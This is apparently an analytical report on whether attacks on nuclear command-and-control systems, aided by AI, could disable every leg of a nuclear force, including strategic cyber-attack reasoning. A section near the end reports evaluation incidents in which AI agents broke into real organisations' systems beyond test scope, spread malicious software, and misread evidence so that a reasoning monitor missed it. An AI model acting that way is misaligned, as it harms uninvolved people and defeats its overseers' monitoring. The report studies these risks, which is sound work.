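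Investigators traced the failure to a replacement circuit card that somebody had not pushed fully into its slot. According to the Associated Press, the gap was an eighth of an inch. The same thing had happened in 1998, and the Air Force had never adopted some of the recommendations from that case. One was to check that the cards were level by laying a straightedge across them after any replacement.

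The Air Force said the squadron's wartime capability was never significantly affected, because airborne crews could have launched the missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Incident Has Zero Impact on New START* agreed about the airborne backup, but noted that the failure could have prevented officers at the base from launching. Nobody activated the backup systems because the country was not on high alert, so the incident did not show how well they would have worked.

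This accident offers little evidence about whether an attack could disable several legs at once. The base's other 100 missiles stayed in contact, as did the 300 in Montana and North Dakota. The fault was in equipment specific to missile fields, and bombers and submarines do not depend on the cables between a control centre and a silo. The accident also happened in peacetime and lasted less than an hour, and no enemy was trying to prolong it or stop the crews from using alternatives.

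The incident is better evidence about common-cause failure within a leg. The five control centres should have been able to stand in for one another, yet one badly fitted card disrupted all of them. Air Force specialists also thought that similar faults had occurred in the late 1990s at the other two missile bases. The whole land-based force evidently shared a weakness of design or maintenance, but it caused faults at different bases in different years, and an attacker would need them to happen at the same time.

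### How an attack on one leg may alert the others

The Scowcroft Commission thought bombers and silo missiles were safer together than either would be alone, because a Soviet attack would take different amounts of time to reach them. Submarines near the American coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, while missiles from the Soviet Union needed about half an hour to reach the silos. If the Soviets delayed the submarine launches so that all the warheads arrived at once, the United States would detect the missiles already on their way from the Soviet Union, and many of its alert bombers would escape. If the submarines fired at the same time as the land-based missiles, explosions at the bomber bases would give the president a reason to launch the silo missiles before the remaining warheads arrived.

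Chelimsky made a similar criticism of strategists who had warned in the same period of a "window of vulnerability" because more accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American silos. She thought they had exaggerated the danger, partly because they had looked at the silos in isolation. The Soviets could not target submerged submarines or alert bombers, so the United States could still retaliate with the thousands of warheads they carried.

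The commission's argument was about missiles and needs some adjustment for cyber operations. Malicious software, unlike an intercontinental missile, does not need half an hour to arrive, so an attacker could in principle disrupt several networks at the same moment. But the attacker would still have to destroy the isolated weapons, and the missiles and submarines used to do so would arrive at different times. The loss of contact might also reveal the attack. In 2010 the Air Force noticed such a loss at once, and security teams spent several hours inspecting all 50 launch sites. Officials also informed the president.

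An alert during the attack could make the attacker less likely to disable all three legs. Suppose the attacker strikes the legs one after another, with a 95% chance of success against each while the victim is unaware. After each strike, there is a 20% chance that the victim notices and warns the remaining forces, which cuts the attacker's chance against each of them to 50%. The chance of disabling all three legs then falls from 86% to about 67%. This is below the earlier minimum of 85% because that minimum assumed a 95% chance against every leg, and an alert lowers the chance against the later ones.

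The victim might also mistake an attack for a technical fault. In 2010 the military became much less worried once it decided that the problem was technical. That was sensible in peacetime, when nearly all communication failures are accidents. During a crisis, a government would probably be more suspicious, especially if two legs lost contact on the same day. An attacker would have the best chance of not alarming the other legs when nobody expected trouble, but it would also have the least reason to start a nuclear war then.

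### Ragged retaliation

A damaged command system may still produce a response, but a worse one. In *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, Yale political scientist Bracken (2020) recalls that American planners expected a Soviet attack on their communications to aim at making the United States strike back with a damaged force, at less than full strength. He calls the result a "ragged" response. Some units would fire late or at the wrong targets, and others would not fire at all.

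By the 1980s, Bracken writes, it had become clear that communications were more vulnerable than the weapons. Planners feared that broken links could paralyse retaliation, in which case buying more weapons would achieve little. The United States spent heavily on protecting the links and clarified who would take charge if leaders died, including by delegating authority in advance. Bracken now thinks the country can be highly confident of retaliating in some form.

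An attacker who needs to prevent all retaliation would gain little from an attack that only reduced, delayed and disorganized it. Even if American crews fired only a tenth of their deployed warheads, over several days and without any sensible plan, the attacker would still face 177 warheads.

Bracken's evidence about how command systems fail comes from September 11, 2001. The hijackers disrupted military communications without trying to. The military's air defence command asked three times for a civil aviation official to join an emergency conference call. It took 14 minutes to add one, and he knew nothing about the emergency procedures. President Bush was in the air and often out of contact. When President Putin called to ask why American forces were going on alert, the White House could not put him through.

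By coincidence, the Air Force was holding a nuclear exercise that involved loading live weapons onto bombers at the Louisiana base where the president's aircraft was about to land. Bracken doubts that any planner would have dared to write such a scenario.

These failures support the fear that a small shock can disrupt the leadership that every leg shares, but they do not show that the legs themselves lost contact. American forces went to a higher state of alert that day, so at least some orders were getting through while the president was hard to reach. Senior people, however, could not reliably find out what was happening or explain it to one another or to Moscow.

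Ragged retaliation is so dangerous partly for the same reason. If leaders can reach only some of their forces, they may be unable to stop the others, and the enemy may be unable to tell an isolated commander's launch from the start of a larger attack. Bracken therefore wants governments to treat damage to an enemy's communications somewhat like civilian casualties, as a harm that planners must estimate beforehand and justify, though he does not propose a ban. He worries that civilian leaders may approve a supposedly conventional attack without realising that it would also damage the links an enemy uses to control its nuclear weapons.

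## Could an attacker know beforehand that it would work?

The success rates used to calculate the odds of joint success, such as 95% against each leg, were assumptions. A government planning a real attack would have to estimate them, and its leaders would have to decide how far to trust the estimates. If nobody can tell an operation with a 99% chance of success from one with a 60% chance, a cautious leader has to treat both as having a 60% chance.

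### Why evidence is scarce

No state is publicly known to have tried to cut a nuclear-armed rival's leaders off from several kinds of forces at once. The closest reported operations were much smaller. Lindsay mentions that Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility, and that the United States may have manipulated data inside North Korean missile systems. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. Governments may have had successes they never disclosed, but each would know only about its own.

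The target is also secret. Austin Long's *A cyber SIOP?* (2017), named after the American plan for nuclear war, compares planning a cyber attack with planning a nuclear one. To strike a bunker with a nuclear weapon, planners mainly need to know the bunker's location, strength and defenses, and they can use the same type of warhead against many other targets. Cyber operations need custom work for each target, and Long calls their intelligence requirements immense.

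Armed forces like to learn about an enemy's systems by examining the real equipment. In 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected with his MiG-25, which let American engineers study an advanced Soviet fighter. Long thinks it unlikely that the United States could obtain a rival's intercontinental missile. A whole command system would be harder still, since it includes hundreds of separate systems and the people who run them. Human sources can fill some of the gaps. Long cites press reports that a Chinese defector may have given the United States extensive information about China's nuclear command system. But China would know about the defection and could change whatever the defector knew about.

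A state could learn more by breaking into the system and looking around, but this would make discovery more likely. Lindsay points out that a government that discovers an intruder in its nuclear command system cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage, because both need the same kind of access. Winter-Levy's warning that a live trial might look like the start of a war therefore applies to spying too.

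Even a perfect picture of the peacetime system would go out of date once a war began. Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, revives a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary. (Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, and is not the Hays of the Federation of American Scientists.) Carter thought that communications would keep changing during a nuclear war. Aircraft would fly in and out of range, batteries would run down, generators would run out of fuel, some links would come back, and operators would try to improvise. Any single figure for the chance of getting a message through would depend on so many assumptions that it would mean very little. Carter was writing about the defender's estimates, but an attacker would have to make the same assumptions about a system it knew less well.

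### How many trials would be enough

Suppose that an attacker could somehow hold realistic trials. If the operation has a success rate of *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least *p*, the attacker needs a run of successes so long that an operation with a lower rate would produce it less than 5% of the time:

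*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*

| Success rate to show | Successes needed in a row | Trials needed if one of them fails |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

An attacker can estimate how many tests without a failure are needed for 95% confidence by dividing three by the highest acceptable failure rate. For a failure rate of 1%, that is about 300 tests. Ten successes without a failure show only that the success rate is at least 74%, and a single success, like Israel's reported one over Syria, shows only that it is at least 5%.

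The numbers hold only if each trial is independent and resembles the real event. Fifty-nine trials by the same team, on the same equipment, against defenders who know they are in an exercise, may provide much less evidence than 59 independent, realistic trials. Each trial would also have to cover the whole operation. Separate tests against submarines, silos and bombers would be easier to arrange, but they would not show whether an alert in one leg would spoil the attack on the others.

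An attacker could rely on understanding the target system instead of testing the attack 2,995 times. Engineers rightly trust a bridge without that many tests because they understand its materials and can test the parts separately. But the attacker would have to understand somebody else's command system as well as an engineer understands a bridge.

### Why thousands of simulated successes can mislead

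An attacker could replace real trials with simulations and repeat them as often as it likes. Ten thousand simulated attacks without a failure would show, by the same formula, a success rate of at least 99.97%, but only against the model. All 10,000 runs share whatever mistakes the model contains, so they are not independent evidence about the real target.

For example, suppose there is a 75% chance that the model is right about everything important. If it is right, the attack will work. If it is wrong, perhaps because the victim has a backup that the attacker's spies missed, the attack has only a 20% chance. The real chance of success is then

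0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80

or 80%. Running the simulation another million times would leave it at 80%. To reach 99%, the attacker would have to be almost 99% sure that the model was right, and no amount of simulation can establish that. Only comparison with the real system can.

Building several models helps if they make different mistakes, but they would all draw on the same intelligence, so a backup that the spies missed would be missing from every model. Simulations are more useful for rejecting plans than for approving them, because a plan that fails even against a simplified target will probably fail against the real one.

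American laboratories rely on simulations to check that ageing warheads would still explode, and can compare the results with data from the 1,054 nuclear tests that the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992. An attacker simulating a rival's command system would have no comparable data from real events. The people who operate the system can also change what they do, whereas a warhead obeys the same physics in war as in peace.

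### What the owner of the system can measure

The United States can test its own command system far more freely than any attacker could, yet the system's reliability is still hard to establish. Hayes analysed SI 526-01, a June 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction sets rules for how the armed services test nuclear weapon systems. The Nautilus Institute obtained a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, but Strategic Command withheld many of the numbers.

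The instruction requires the services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to release a weapon in time. Where feasible, a missile flight test should begin with an exercise launch order, to cover the whole chain from message to launch. Strategic Command also grades some individual radio links. For one of them, a connection rate of 99% over a year is fully satisfactory, and less than 96% is unacceptable.

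But when planners calculate the chance that a weapon will reach its target, they leave out the chance that the crew will receive and act on the launch order. They multiply the weapon's chance of surviving until launch by its technical reliability, its chance of getting through enemy defences and its chance of clearing high ground on the way. In Hayes's example, a missile is 90% reliable and its crew has an 85% chance of receiving and acting on a valid order. The combined chance is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, but a planner who left out the order would use 90%.

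Hayes concludes that the overall probability of positive control, the "always" requirement, is unknown. The public certainly does not know it, because the performance figures are classified. The figures are also hard to combine, because each service can choose its own method of calculating them, subject to approval. But Strategic Command may know the overall probability. An official with both numbers could quickly multiply them, and the command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

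The more serious difficulty is that the figures come from peacetime. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. If each of those roughly 820 days counts as an independent trial, we can be 95% confident that the system works on at least 99.6% of days. But no enemy attacked the system during that time. Hyten also said he could not really explain why it worked so well, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier in many different ways.

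Proper tests of the whole chain are much rarer than days without a failure. Twice a year, Air Force crews practise launching Minuteman missiles, going through every step except the launch. If each exercise counted as one trial, 59 successes would take about 30 years, and the equipment would change during that time.

Hayes worries that these measurements make American leaders too confident that they could control a nuclear war. A foreign attacker, which wants the system to fail, faces a harder version of the same problem. It would have to predict how far it could reduce the probability that the system would work in wartime, which the owner cannot measure even with full access and decades of exercises. The system might still be much more fragile than the Americans believe, and an attack might succeed easily, but the attacker would have no good way of finding that out beforehand.

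### Stuxnet and Canopy Wing

Stuxnet shows how much preparation a state may need even when it can rehearse. Researchers at the security company Symantec traced its development to 2005, and outsiders did not discover it until 2010. In 2011 the New York Times reported that Israel had tested it at the Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges like Iran's. The attackers therefore seem to have had a working copy of their target, but nobody is likely to have such a copy of a rival's NC3.

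Even so, Stuxnet broke only about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, by a common outside estimate, and Iran soon replaced them. The attackers might have broken more with a cruder attack, but they apparently wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns. However, they had several attempts, releasing at least three versions in 2009 and 2010, so they could improve one that disappointed them. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would probably get only one attempt.

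Stuxnet became public after it spread to computers outside the Iranian facilities, where security researchers found and analyzed it. Long notes that it did no widespread damage outside the facilities. But Iran then knew what had happened to its centrifuges.

An attacker also has to prepare before a crisis. Long writes that American officials considered cyber operations against Libyan air defences in 2011 and apparently rejected them, partly because they would have taken too long to prepare. He thinks planners will often be unable to improvise against well-protected military targets, so they need to gain access in advance. They may then have to maintain that access and keep it secret for years.

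Canopy Wing, a Cold War US programme for degrading Soviet command and control, did not stay secret. Published accounts usually attribute the leak to James Hall, a US Army warrant officer who sold documents to East Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Lindsay quotes one or more Warsaw Pact officials as later recalling that the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Their fear is poor evidence that it would have worked, since they knew about it only from espionage.

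The FBI did not arrest Hall until December 1988, so American planners may have counted for some time on a plan that the other side had already read. Their own tests would not have revealed this. If the Soviets had secretly changed their procedures, the programme would have become less likely to succeed without any drop in American confidence.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret and the time they have to keep it. Suppose that 500 people know about an operation, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving it away in any year. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If only 20 people knew, it would be about 10%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that AI could make a leak less likely by doing most of the work, so that far fewer people would need to know about the operation. This advantage has little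 to do with AI's skill at hacking.

### What AI would change

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says sufficiently capable AI could remove one obstacle to cyber operations, the need to plan them far in advance. Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of human experts is the main limit on what such operations have achieved strategically, and he expects AI to relieve it. With the extra labour from AI, an attacker could build better models of the target, rehearse against many more versions of it and analyse the results faster. The attacker could also update its model whenever the victim changed its equipment.

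The better models would matter most, because they would reduce the error that extra rehearsals cannot remove. AI could search huge collections of documents and intercepted messages for contradictions, and compare the model's predictions with events the attacker can observe without interfering, such as the victim's exercises. In the earlier example, raising the chance that the model is right from 75% to 95% would raise the real chance of success from 80% to 96%, which still leaves a one-in-25 chance of failure. Better models are probably the best reason to think that the sceptics' argument about testing will weaken over time.

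The attacker would also need to know that the right figure was 95% and not 75%. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 95% likely happen about 95% of the time, which researchers check by comparing many forecasts with what happened. Attacks on nuclear command systems have no outcomes to compare. An AI system with an excellent record on commercial networks and the attacker's own military networks might still be badly overconfident about an enemy's wartime system, because it would be working in conditions new to it.

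Leaders could ask the system to explain its prediction, but they might not be able to rely on the explanation. Erica Lonergan notes in her essay for Perry World House that even the engineers who develop generative AI models find it difficult to work out how a model reached a particular prediction. Asking several systems would help only if they drew on different sources. If they all relied on the same stolen documents, their agreement would not show that the documents were accurate.

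The victim might have forged some of those documents. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states could manipulate their missile tests to mislead any AI system that learns from watching them. The defenders of a command network could similarly let an intruder find a convincing imitation of it. An attacker that built its model from the imitation might succeed in every rehearsal and then fail against the real network. Long cites earlier work by Gartzke and Lindsay on how a clever defender can use deception to cripple an attack.

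### Geist's argument about deception

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that AI may help states hide things more than it helps other states find them. Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He is reacting to a long history of overoptimistic predictions. In the 1990s, for instance, the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Missile crews can still hide their launchers, although that period ended in 2025.

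*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book, explains his view that more data will not solve the problem. Some of the data will be wrong, because of faulty sensors or because an enemy planted it. Analysts therefore need a theory of which data to ignore, but they cannot get a reliable one from the data, because any evidence for it might be false too.

Making sense of the data may also take too long. If analysts have 20 sightings of possible missile launchers, each either real or a decoy, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. With 100 sightings, there are more than 10³⁰. More sensors would rule out some combinations but also produce more sightings to explain. In Geist's view, the computing needed for a complete and correct picture grows faster than the computing available, so the answer might come too late to be useful.

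The hiding side can also use AI to make its forces harder to find. Geist and Blumenthal describe a technique in which one machine-learning system produces fakes while another tries to detect them, and both improve by competing. It is best known for realistic pictures of people who do not exist, but armed forces could use it to imitate the sensor readings of real military targets. They could also create scenes that make no sense to either people or machines. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of such deceptions a "fog of war machine". The hider has an advantage in building one because it has full data about its own forces, while the finder's data is incomplete and possibly forged.

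Lin admires the book but offers the best reply to its argument about computing. The discouraging results from computer science apply to the worst case, and the cases commanders meet may be much easier. Finding an approximate answer can also take far less computing than finding the best one. If the system's designers understand the problem well enough to simplify it safely, AI could still help a great deal.

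This reply works well for most of warfare, where finding 80% of the enemy's launchers is a good result. It works less well for a disarming strike, because each missed launcher can retaliate and the hider will deliberately try to create the worst case. Still, the problem is easier than the huge number of combinations suggests. A good algorithm does not check them all, and one clear photograph can settle a sighting whatever the other 99 turn out to be. Geist's point about unreliable data is stronger than his point about computing, because a faster computer would not make the data more reliable.

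Hiders have a testing problem too, because they cannot try out their decoys on the enemy's real analysts. A decoy that fools radar may not fool a camera or a spy. Geist and Blumenthal themselves quote Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove deception will work. But an attacker needs to be nearly certain of success, so hiders can deter an attack by making the enemy unsure, even if they are not certain their deception will work.

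Another review, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, reports that Geist expects a "deception-dominant" world, in which states protect themselves by confusing their enemies about what is happening. Geist and Blumenthal expect countries to feel less secure when they cannot tell what their rivals are hiding. Efforts to build trust would also suffer, because each side would suspect the other of staging what it showed.

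Geist's view does not fit easily with one of the main arguments for optimism about cyber defence. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, thinks that AI will help defenders because it "excels at detection but struggles with deception". Both arguments favour the victim of a disarming attack, but Geist's depends on AI helping the victim hide its launchers, and Maschmeyer's on AI failing to help intruders hide in the victim's networks. If AI proves good at deception in general, launchers will be safer but networks will be more exposed, and if it proves better at detection, the reverse will be true. Both could be right if faking a launcher is easier for AI than hiding inside a guarded network, but sceptics who rely on both claims need to argue for that.

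### Checking in the middle of an attack

An attacker that wasn't certain of success might attack in stages. It could disrupt the victim's communications first, and launch its missiles only after confirming that the disruption had worked. If the first stage failed, the attacker would lose its secrecy and might face a severe crisis, but it might still avoid a nuclear war.

The check would be difficult. Long imagines an officer telling pilots that an enemy's air defences no longer work, even though photographs show them intact. The enemy might have faked the failure to lure the aircraft into an ambush, so Long recommends confirming it through an independent source. This is feasible for air defences because another aircraft can monitor the signals their radars give off. But a submarine on patrol normally stays silent, so the attacker could not tell whether it had lost contact or was still receiving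 messages. The attacker might be able to confirm that a particular transmitter had stopped working, but not that the crew had no other way of receiving orders.

Waiting to confirm that the first stage had worked would also give the victim time to react. The victim might notice the loss of contact within minutes and send out its mobile launchers and bombers. If the victim were Russia, its published policy would already allow it to consider using nuclear weapons. The attacker would lose more of the first stage's advantage the longer it waited, but without waiting it would again have to rely on its simulations.

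## Does AI help attackers or defenders of nuclear command systems more?

By late 2026, AI models could break into small computer networks on their own and prove that some widely used software was free of certain errors. Researchers have shown these abilities on systems much easier to attack or verify than a nuclear command system. The evidence suggests that AI helps attackers most where software is exposed and repairs are slow, and helps defenders most where a single owner controls the whole system and has years to secure it. A single government controls each NC3 system, but repairs are slow, so which side AI helps more depends a good deal on what governments do while they modernize.

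### What frontier models could do by late 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model with unusual skill in cybersecurity. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic first shared it with companies that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their products. In June it released a somewhat stronger model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is the same model without those safeguards (Anthropic 2026).

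The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test was to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which requires 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts.

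AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model managed it in six of ten attempts. It also took over a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site, in three of ten attempts. No model had taken over Cooling Tower before. These samples are small, and six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%.

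AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at AISI's longest tasks, which go up to 12 hours. If the length kept doubling every 4.7 months from there, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about three years. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, but the shortage of skilled labour that Lindsay described in 2019 is easing fast.

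Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. On about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above the 2025 level, but Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may reflect spending. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AI may find little in software that many people have already checked carefully.

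These abilities have spread quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model did about as well as Anthropic's on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest one. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight, anyone can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it.

### From a flaw to lasting access

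When a program is available for anyone to download, an attacker can use an AI model to read the code and repeatedly test attacks on a copy without alerting the owner. To disable a nuclear command system, which can't be downloaded, the attacker would have to gain access to the equipment, understand it, remain undetected and act at the right moment, and skill at exploiting flaws helps with only some of these tasks.

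Many military networks are not connected to the internet, so hacking skill alone does not get an attacker in. The attacker also needs an insider, a compromised supplier or some other route. AISI's tests on simulated networks do not cover this step, because each test begins after the intruder has gained access.

The variety and age of NC3 systems also make them harder for AI to attack. Much of AI models' skill with software comes from training on public code and manuals, and neither is public for a good deal of NC3. A model that can attack Linux might need stolen documents before it could attack a custom message terminal from the 1970s. This protection lasts only until somebody steals the documents, and old software may be poorly defended once an intruder reaches it. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of American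 weapon systems under development, mostly without being noticed. Those were not nuclear command systems, but the finding is a reason not to assume that secret military systems are well protected.

An AI's ability to stay hidden is probably the hardest part to judge from public tests. The networks that Mythos Preview took over had no active defenders, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. An attacker on NC3 might have to avoid discovery for years. Suppose a defender has a 1% chance each week of discovering an intruder in a system. The intruder's chance of staying hidden for two years is 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 35%. If the attacker must stay hidden in three systems, and the discoveries are independent, the chance of doing so in all three falls to about 4%.

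These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the weekly risk of detection. If AI helped the intruder cut that risk to 0.1%, the chance of staying hidden in all three systems would rise to 73%. If AI helped the defender double it to 2%, by going through records of network activity that no human staff could read, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. No public test shows whether AI would raise or lower the weekly risk on a military network, though the answer matters more for NC3 than any score AISI or Epoch AI reports.

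| Task | What public tests showed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Find a flaw in software the attacker can copy | Strong, but weaker on heavily audited code |
| Turn the flaw into a working attack | Strong, and improving quickly |
| Take over a small network from inside | Often successful without defenders; the hardest of the better-secured networks remained unbeaten |
| Reach an isolated military system | No public test |
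| Stay there unnoticed for months or years | No public test |
| Disrupt several such systems at a chosen moment | No public test |

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Defenders have the same models, and can use them first if the developer shares them early, as Anthropic did. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

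But a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported in May that Claude Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, about 6,200 of them probably serious, and that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. Two weeks later, Schneier noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for outsiders to make sense of its data. In November Anthropic lowered its count of flaws reported to maintainers, which had been somewhat inflated, mainly by duplicates.

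Suppose a system contains 100 flaws. An attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one, and a defender has a 90% chance of finding and repairing it. If the two searches are independent, the attacker will know of five unrepaired flaws on average, and has a 99% chance of knowing of at least one. If the defender repaired 99% of the flaws, that chance would still be 39%. Assuming independence is pessimistic for the defender, however, because two sides using similar models will tend to find the same flaws, and the attacker cannot use a flaw once the defender has repaired it.

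A nuclear command system has some advantages over open-source software. Its owner does not depend on volunteers, and an outsider without the code has far less than a 50% chance of finding any given flaw. But repairs are slower because operators cannot readily switch off a warning network to install an update, and they have to test each repair thoroughly in case it blocks an order. Some of the original suppliers may also no longer exist. A government could therefore have a nearly complete list of its own flaws for years before it had repaired them, and an enemy that stole the list would be better off than if the government had never compiled it.

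### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can prove that a program will never fail in a specified way, which testing cannot do. An engineer writes a mathematical proof that the program has some stated property, and another program checks every step. Writing such proofs used to take too long for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that many other programs reuse). In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

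EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries. For any input smaller than 64 megabytes, each program will finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. This is a strong result because the proofs rule out memory errors for every permitted input, including those no tester would have thought of, and Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of the serious security flaws in some major products to such errors.

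The guarantee assumes Linux running on one kind of processor, and it relies on mathematical models of both. It does not cover code that the test programs never reach, larger inputs or faulty hardware. It also does not show that a library gives correct answers, so a message program that rejected every genuine launch order would still pass if it did not crash.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, make the general point in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model and specification. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Formal proof suits the "never" half of nuclear control fairly well, because an engineer can specify that a device must not release a weapon without a valid code, then prove that its software meets that requirement. The "always" half is harder to specify, because an order has to get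 through after an attack has destroyed some unknown part of the network. A proof about software also doesn't protect against severed cables or against operators who are dead or disloyal.

Even with these limits, proofs may be the most durable advantage that AI gives defenders. The owner has the code and can verify it, while an attacker usually lacks the code and would gain nothing comparable from a proof. If a proof is sound and its assumptions about the machine are correct, even a more capable AI model can't find an error of the kind it rules out. The practical obstacle is that much of NC3 runs on unusual equipment that someone would first have to describe mathematically, whereas the 123 libraries are public code for ordinary computers.

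### When an agent misjudges its surroundings

An attacker using AI agents would have to rely on their judgement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and published a longer assessment of the first three. In all four tests, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

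An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it recognised the error, but it carried on in most reruns from points in the same record. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target.

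Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. The model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic attributes this behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

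The British institute, AISI, had a similar incident with the same model, Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems on July 28. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

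These incidents are evidence of ability as well as poor judgement, because the models did get into real systems, though nothing suggests those systems were guarded like NC3. An agent that sometimes breaks into the wrong system may still be useful to a thief, but it is too risky for a surprise operation against a nuclear power. Software turning up on 15 strangers' computers is the kind of mistake that exposed Stuxnet. If an operation used 50 agents, and each had an independent 1% chance of making a conspicuous error, the chance of at least one such error would be about 40%.

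The bias may also make agents easier to deceive. On the real internet, it was convenient for agents to believe that everything was fake. An agent with the same tendency inside a defender's imitation of a command network might conclude that the network was real, because that would be the convenient belief there, and report that it had penetrated the target. An attacker would need to test for this, which Anthropic did not do.

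The inference should not go much further. The models had received false information about where they were, and an attacking military would try to avoid that. Newer models also did better in a simulated test based on the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign that the agents had tried to hide what they did or had worked together. An attacker could also have people approve the riskiest steps, but would lose some of the speed and secrecy that made AI attractive.

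Defenders who let agents guard or repair a nuclear system would face the same problem, and a reckless repair could be as damaging as an attack. Checking the agent's written reasoning may not be enough. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning treated its environment as simulated, which led the monitor to do the same.

### What modernization changes

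Until 2019, an American computer system that helps coordinate the nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. Equipment of that age is slow and hard to maintain, but it has few connections and contains little that modern AI models were trained on. Digital replacements are easier to monitor, update and verify, but their software is closer to the kind that AI models handle best. If a classified system contains a commercial chip or an open-source library, an attacker can get a copy of that part and practise on it, even if the rest of the system is secret. Shared suppliers also increase the risk of common-cause failure, because one company's faulty update could reach equipment that serves several legs of the triad.

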